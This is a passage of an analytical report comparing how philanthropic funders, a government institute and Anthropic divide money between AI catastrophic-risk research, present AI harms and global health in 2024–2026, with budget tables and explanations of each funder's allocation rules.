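The 10% referred to all of Open Philanthropy's capital, most of which it planned to spend much later, so it hadn't changed its mind. It held more in reserve for long-termist work because it thought such work was generally less ready to absorb money than near-termist work. One year's grants are poor evidence of a funder's intentions, since it can plan to spend half its money on catastrophic risks and still spend far less than half on them for years.

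### From $168 million to over $1 billion

The table shows three parts of Coefficient Giving's recent budgets, in millions of dollars. The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 are the yearly average of a three-year, $300 million commitment that Coefficient Giving made in 2023.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 (on track) |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |
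| GiveWell's recommendations | About 100 | About 100 | 1,000 |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches how to make AI systems act as people intend.

The commitments to global health grew even faster. Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, and referred back to the "straightforward charity" of 2018 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later it raised its 2026 allocation from $175 million to $1 billion. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

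Coefficient Giving's AI work received about three and a half times as much as GiveWell's recommendations in 2025, but the two commitments are about equal in 2026. Both grew in dollars, and the AI figures on their own suggest a sharp turn towards catastrophic risk. As a proportion of the two combined, however, AI funding fell.

It is also unclear whether the organisation met its 2018 expectation. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, so at most 35% went to AI safety, security and field-building, and at most 42% to those areas and biosecurity combined. Other grants, such as those that help people move into careers in these fields, might also count as long-termist.

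None of this money is budgeted for present-harm work on AI, although one programme comes closer to the overlap between work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* describes a $10–30 million call for projects on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, including ways to help those countries adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets.

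### Why published totals disagree

In his March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put funding for technical AI safety alone at $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. The $168 million and $351 million figures also include security and field-building. Technical safety funding more than tripled, while the wider category roughly doubled. Comparing the letter's 2024 figure with the later post's 2025 figure would wrongly suggest almost eightfold growth.

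Commitments also differ from grants. Reid reports that by the end of November, Coefficient Giving had made 30 grants from GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, worth about $373 million, although it had committed $1 billion for the year. Many AI grants also cover several years. Coefficient Giving gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust. The two grants total about $138 million in commitments but only about $58 million a year in spending.

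Adding up different funders' totals can count the same money twice. GiveWell reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects about $1 billion or more in 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). These totals include money from Coefficient Giving. In the summer of 2026 the two organisations announced a joint grant of $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of it, partly out of the $1 billion commitment. Counting the grant, the commitment and GiveWell's yearly total as separate sums would exaggerate the money available for global health.

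### Why the budgets grew

Berger used to run the global health side of the organisation and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the March letter he wrote that he had half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it hadn't. Even so, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because the same few grantmakers could either expand existing projects or help to found new organisations, which would absorb little money until 2027 or 2028.

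Six months later Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, reported that AI giving was on course to nearly triple. She cited the expected wave of new donors and said that many experts, and she herself, now expected transformative AI sooner. Her staff had also become much faster, and were evidently getting more done than Berger had expected in March. They approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

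For global health, Coefficient Giving uses something much closer to a formula. It tries to equalise marginal returns between GiveWell's recommendations and its own health grants, which requires a common measure. In 2025 researchers from the two organisations scored samples of each other's grants. The two teams nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. It gave both teams' views equal weight, corrected its figure for how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from better health, and concluded that GiveWell's grants were 44% better relative to its own than it had thought. The $175 million followed largely from that calculation.

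In July the same method led to an allocation of $1 billion, nearly six times the earlier one, although there was no new evidence about bed nets. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason was that the organisation now expected much more money for global health in future years, from Good Ventures and other donors. That money would fund the best remaining projects, so it made sense to spend more before it arrived. Coefficient Giving therefore raised the most it would pay to save a year of healthy life from $50 to $100.

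That expectation is fragile. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the future money as the product of three uncertain quantities: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that will soon go to charity, and the share of those donations that will go to global health. If each were half what the organisation expects, the total would be an eighth of what it expects.

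Coefficient Giving also raised its global health budget because of its beliefs about AI. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid, so money for global health would do more good now than later. In the running example, an adviser who becomes more worried about AI has to take money from something else, but Coefficient Giving could raise both budgets at once because its donors can spend their fortune faster.

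Reid, who leads the global health work, says the main reason for the increase was Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. He and Berger disagree about one of the other reasons, worldview diversification. Berger thinks it gives support for GiveWell some extra value, while Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for it. They approved the same budget despite this disagreement. Stix and Maas recommended a similar approach to AI policy.

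No similar calculation exists for the split between AI and global health. Weighing worldviews by their credibility could justify $1 billion for AI in 2026, but it could also have justified $500 million.

### Longview, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences

Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for very rich donors and also runs its own funds. According to one of its staff, it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The total on its website grew from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Since Longview mostly makes recommendations, its split depends on what its clients already care about and how far its advisers can persuade them.

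The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Most of the money goes to reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Its S-process is one of the most explicit procedures any funder uses, but it mainly chooses among projects after Jaan Tallinn has decided what the money is for. His published priorities include liability laws, off-switches and speed limits on AI development. Two of the fund's three panels in 2025 focused on freedom and fairness, so a few of its grants could count as present-harm work.

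Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, spends most of its AI money on using AI for science. It started a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety in 2025. Its calls for 2026, listed in Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, include one that offers $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, and others on new kinds of computer hardware and predicting how materials behave. Schmidt Sciences sets the topic and the size of the awards in advance, so the final split depends partly on how many good proposals university researchers submit.

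### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of these. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth about $140 billion and rights to further shares worth $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That year it gave away about $41 million, or one dollar for every $4,000 it owned.

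Nearly all of that went to community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 American organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a second round, which divided $50 million among 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts or journalism. These nonprofits can use any AI tools, or none. The grants help communities cope with AI and benefit from it, but they pay for very little research.

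In March 2026 OpenAI announced that its foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programmes. Some of this money is the first instalment of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The second round of community grants was therefore about a twentieth of the $1 billion.

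The OpenAI Foundation hasn't published what share of its money goes to each cause, and its list of causes has already changed. By the autumn, its website listed life sciences, AI resilience and civil society as its three initial priorities, and jobs no longer had a separate heading. AI resilience covers both present harms and catastrophic risk, since it includes the effects of AI on young people as well as biosecurity and the safety of AI models.

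The people the OpenAI Foundation hires may influence how it divides its money more than any rule does. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would lead AI resilience, and that Jacob Trefethen, who had run a similar portfolio at Coefficient Giving, would lead life sciences and health. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board.

The foundation becomes richer when OpenAI grows, but some of the researchers it ought to fund might recommend that OpenAI slow down. Coefficient Giving has a smaller version of this problem because it sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies for charitable reasons. Since October, its policy has been to pass any shares it receives from such investments straight to the Against Malaria Foundation.

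### Money that rises and falls with AI

Much of the money that funders expect depends on the AI industry. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of grants was waiting for two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

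In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety work if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft reported getting a 10% estimate for such a loss from the AI model Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI.

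Another comment on the draft was that this might not matter, because safety funding would be much less valuable if AI stalled. That is a fair point about catastrophe work, since the money would disappear just when the danger seemed more distant, but it doesn't hold for present harms. A family that lost its benefits because of faulty software would need help just as much after a crash, and a donor whose fortune had shrunk by four-fifths would have less to give. Funders of present-harm work therefore have a stronger reason to look for money from outside the industry.

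### Foundations that start from present harms

In November 2023 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, pledged more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, to protect democracy and civil rights, help workers, and hold companies and governments accountable for how they use AI. In October 2025 MacArthur and Omidyar Network led a partly different group of ten in starting Humanity AI, which plans to give $500 million over five years. Its five areas are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security.

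The coalition's stated principle is that ordinary people, and not only a few technology companies, should decide how AI develops. It announced no shares for the five areas and gave no estimate of how much harm each dollar would prevent. The areas closely resemble its members' existing missions. The Lumina Foundation, for instance, works on education after high school, and the Mellon Foundation is a major supporter of the arts and humanities. This overlap helps because each foundation already employs people who know its field, but a harm outside every member's mission could easily go unfunded.

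Humanity AI's plan averages $100 million a year, and Coefficient Giving is on course to commit $1 billion to AI in 2026. On those figures, 91% of their combined money would go to catastrophe work, the same share the 10% group wants in the running example. The match is a coincidence. The comparison covers only two funders and leaves out universities, governments, companies' own research and civil-rights groups that pay for AI work from their general budgets. Some of Humanity AI's education and culture grants may also have little to do with preventing harm.

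### A government's dividing line

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after putting £100 million into the taskforce that preceded it. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks that affect security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its budget that year was about £66 million.

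The institute works on some present harms, such as criminals' use of AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse, but leaves out others, such as biased decisions about welfare or hiring. Ministers drew this line according to what threatens public safety and national security, so it doesn't separate present harms from catastrophes. Other public bodies can still deal with bias, so the institute's programme is only part of the British state's answer.

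Most of the institute's money pays for its own staff to test AI models and do research, but it also gives grants. In 2024 the government promised up to £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, from deepfakes to failures in critical services. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from itself and partners including Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. Irving was the institute's chief scientist at the time. The $160 million his new organisation has received from Coefficient Giving is more than the institute's whole budget for 2025, though it may have to last several years.

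### Anthropic's three scenarios

AI companies also have to divide research money. In a March 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic described its research as a portfolio across three scenarios.

- **Optimistic:** Advanced AI has very little chance of causing a catastrophe through safety failures, because techniques that already exist are largely good enough. The main dangers left are deliberate misuse and social disruption.
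- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is a plausible result, and avoiding it takes a great deal of scientific and engineering work.
- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can reliably control very capable AI. The most useful research then collects evidence of this, so that the world can be persuaded not to build such systems.

Anthropic wanted to find out which scenario was true and to do research that would be useful in more than one. It didn't say how likely it thought each scenario was or how much it would spend on each.

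In Anthropic's scenarios, a more dangerous world calls for different research. The running example misses this because a higher p there always means more catastrophe work of the same kind. Better training methods would be most valuable in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, they could do harm by making people falsely confident, and the money should go to tests and warnings. Two advisers who both put p at 50% could therefore disagree about nearly every grant if one thought the problem was hard and the other thought it was insoluble.

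Anthropic's position has also changed since 2023. Pledged shares in the company and donations promised by its founders could pay for a great deal of research elsewhere, and the donors don't have to divide their money the way the company does.

### Rules, convictions and limits

Only the split between GiveWell's recommendations and Coefficient Giving's own health grants follows closely from a published calculation, and the result depended heavily on a forecast of other people's giving. The S-process is also a rule for dividing money, but it applies after Tallinn has chosen the purpose and the evaluators.

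Donors' convictions explain most of the larger divisions, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's focus on extinction, Longview's recommendations to its clients, Humanity AI's five areas and, to a large extent, how much Good Ventures gives to everything. The British institute depends on ministers' convictions in much the same way.

How quickly funders spend depends mainly on staff and available projects. Shortages of these held back Open Philanthropy's long-termist giving in 2018, led to Berger's caution in March 2026, and probably explain much of the OpenAI Foundation's slow start. A low budget for catastrophe work in any one year may therefore mean that a funder thinks the risk is small, or only that it hasn't yet found enough people to fund.

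| Funder | Sum | Division | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI: $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026. GiveWell's recommendations: $1 billion for 2026 | Global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, animals | Credibility of each worldview, without a formula; equal marginal returns within global health |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Varies by client | Advice to each donor |
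| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 2025 | Mostly extinction risk, with panels on freedom and fairness | Tallinn's priorities, then the S-process |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for its 2025 AI safety programme | Mostly AI for science, some AI safety | Open calls with fixed topics and award sizes |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $41 million in 2025, $1 billion approved in 2026 | Life sciences, AI resilience, civil society | AI should benefit all of humanity; no published shares |
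| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | People should shape AI's future; no published shares |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million in 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, control of AI | Serious risks to security, not bias or free speech |
| Anthropic (own research) | Not published | Optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios | Prefer research that helps in several scenarios |
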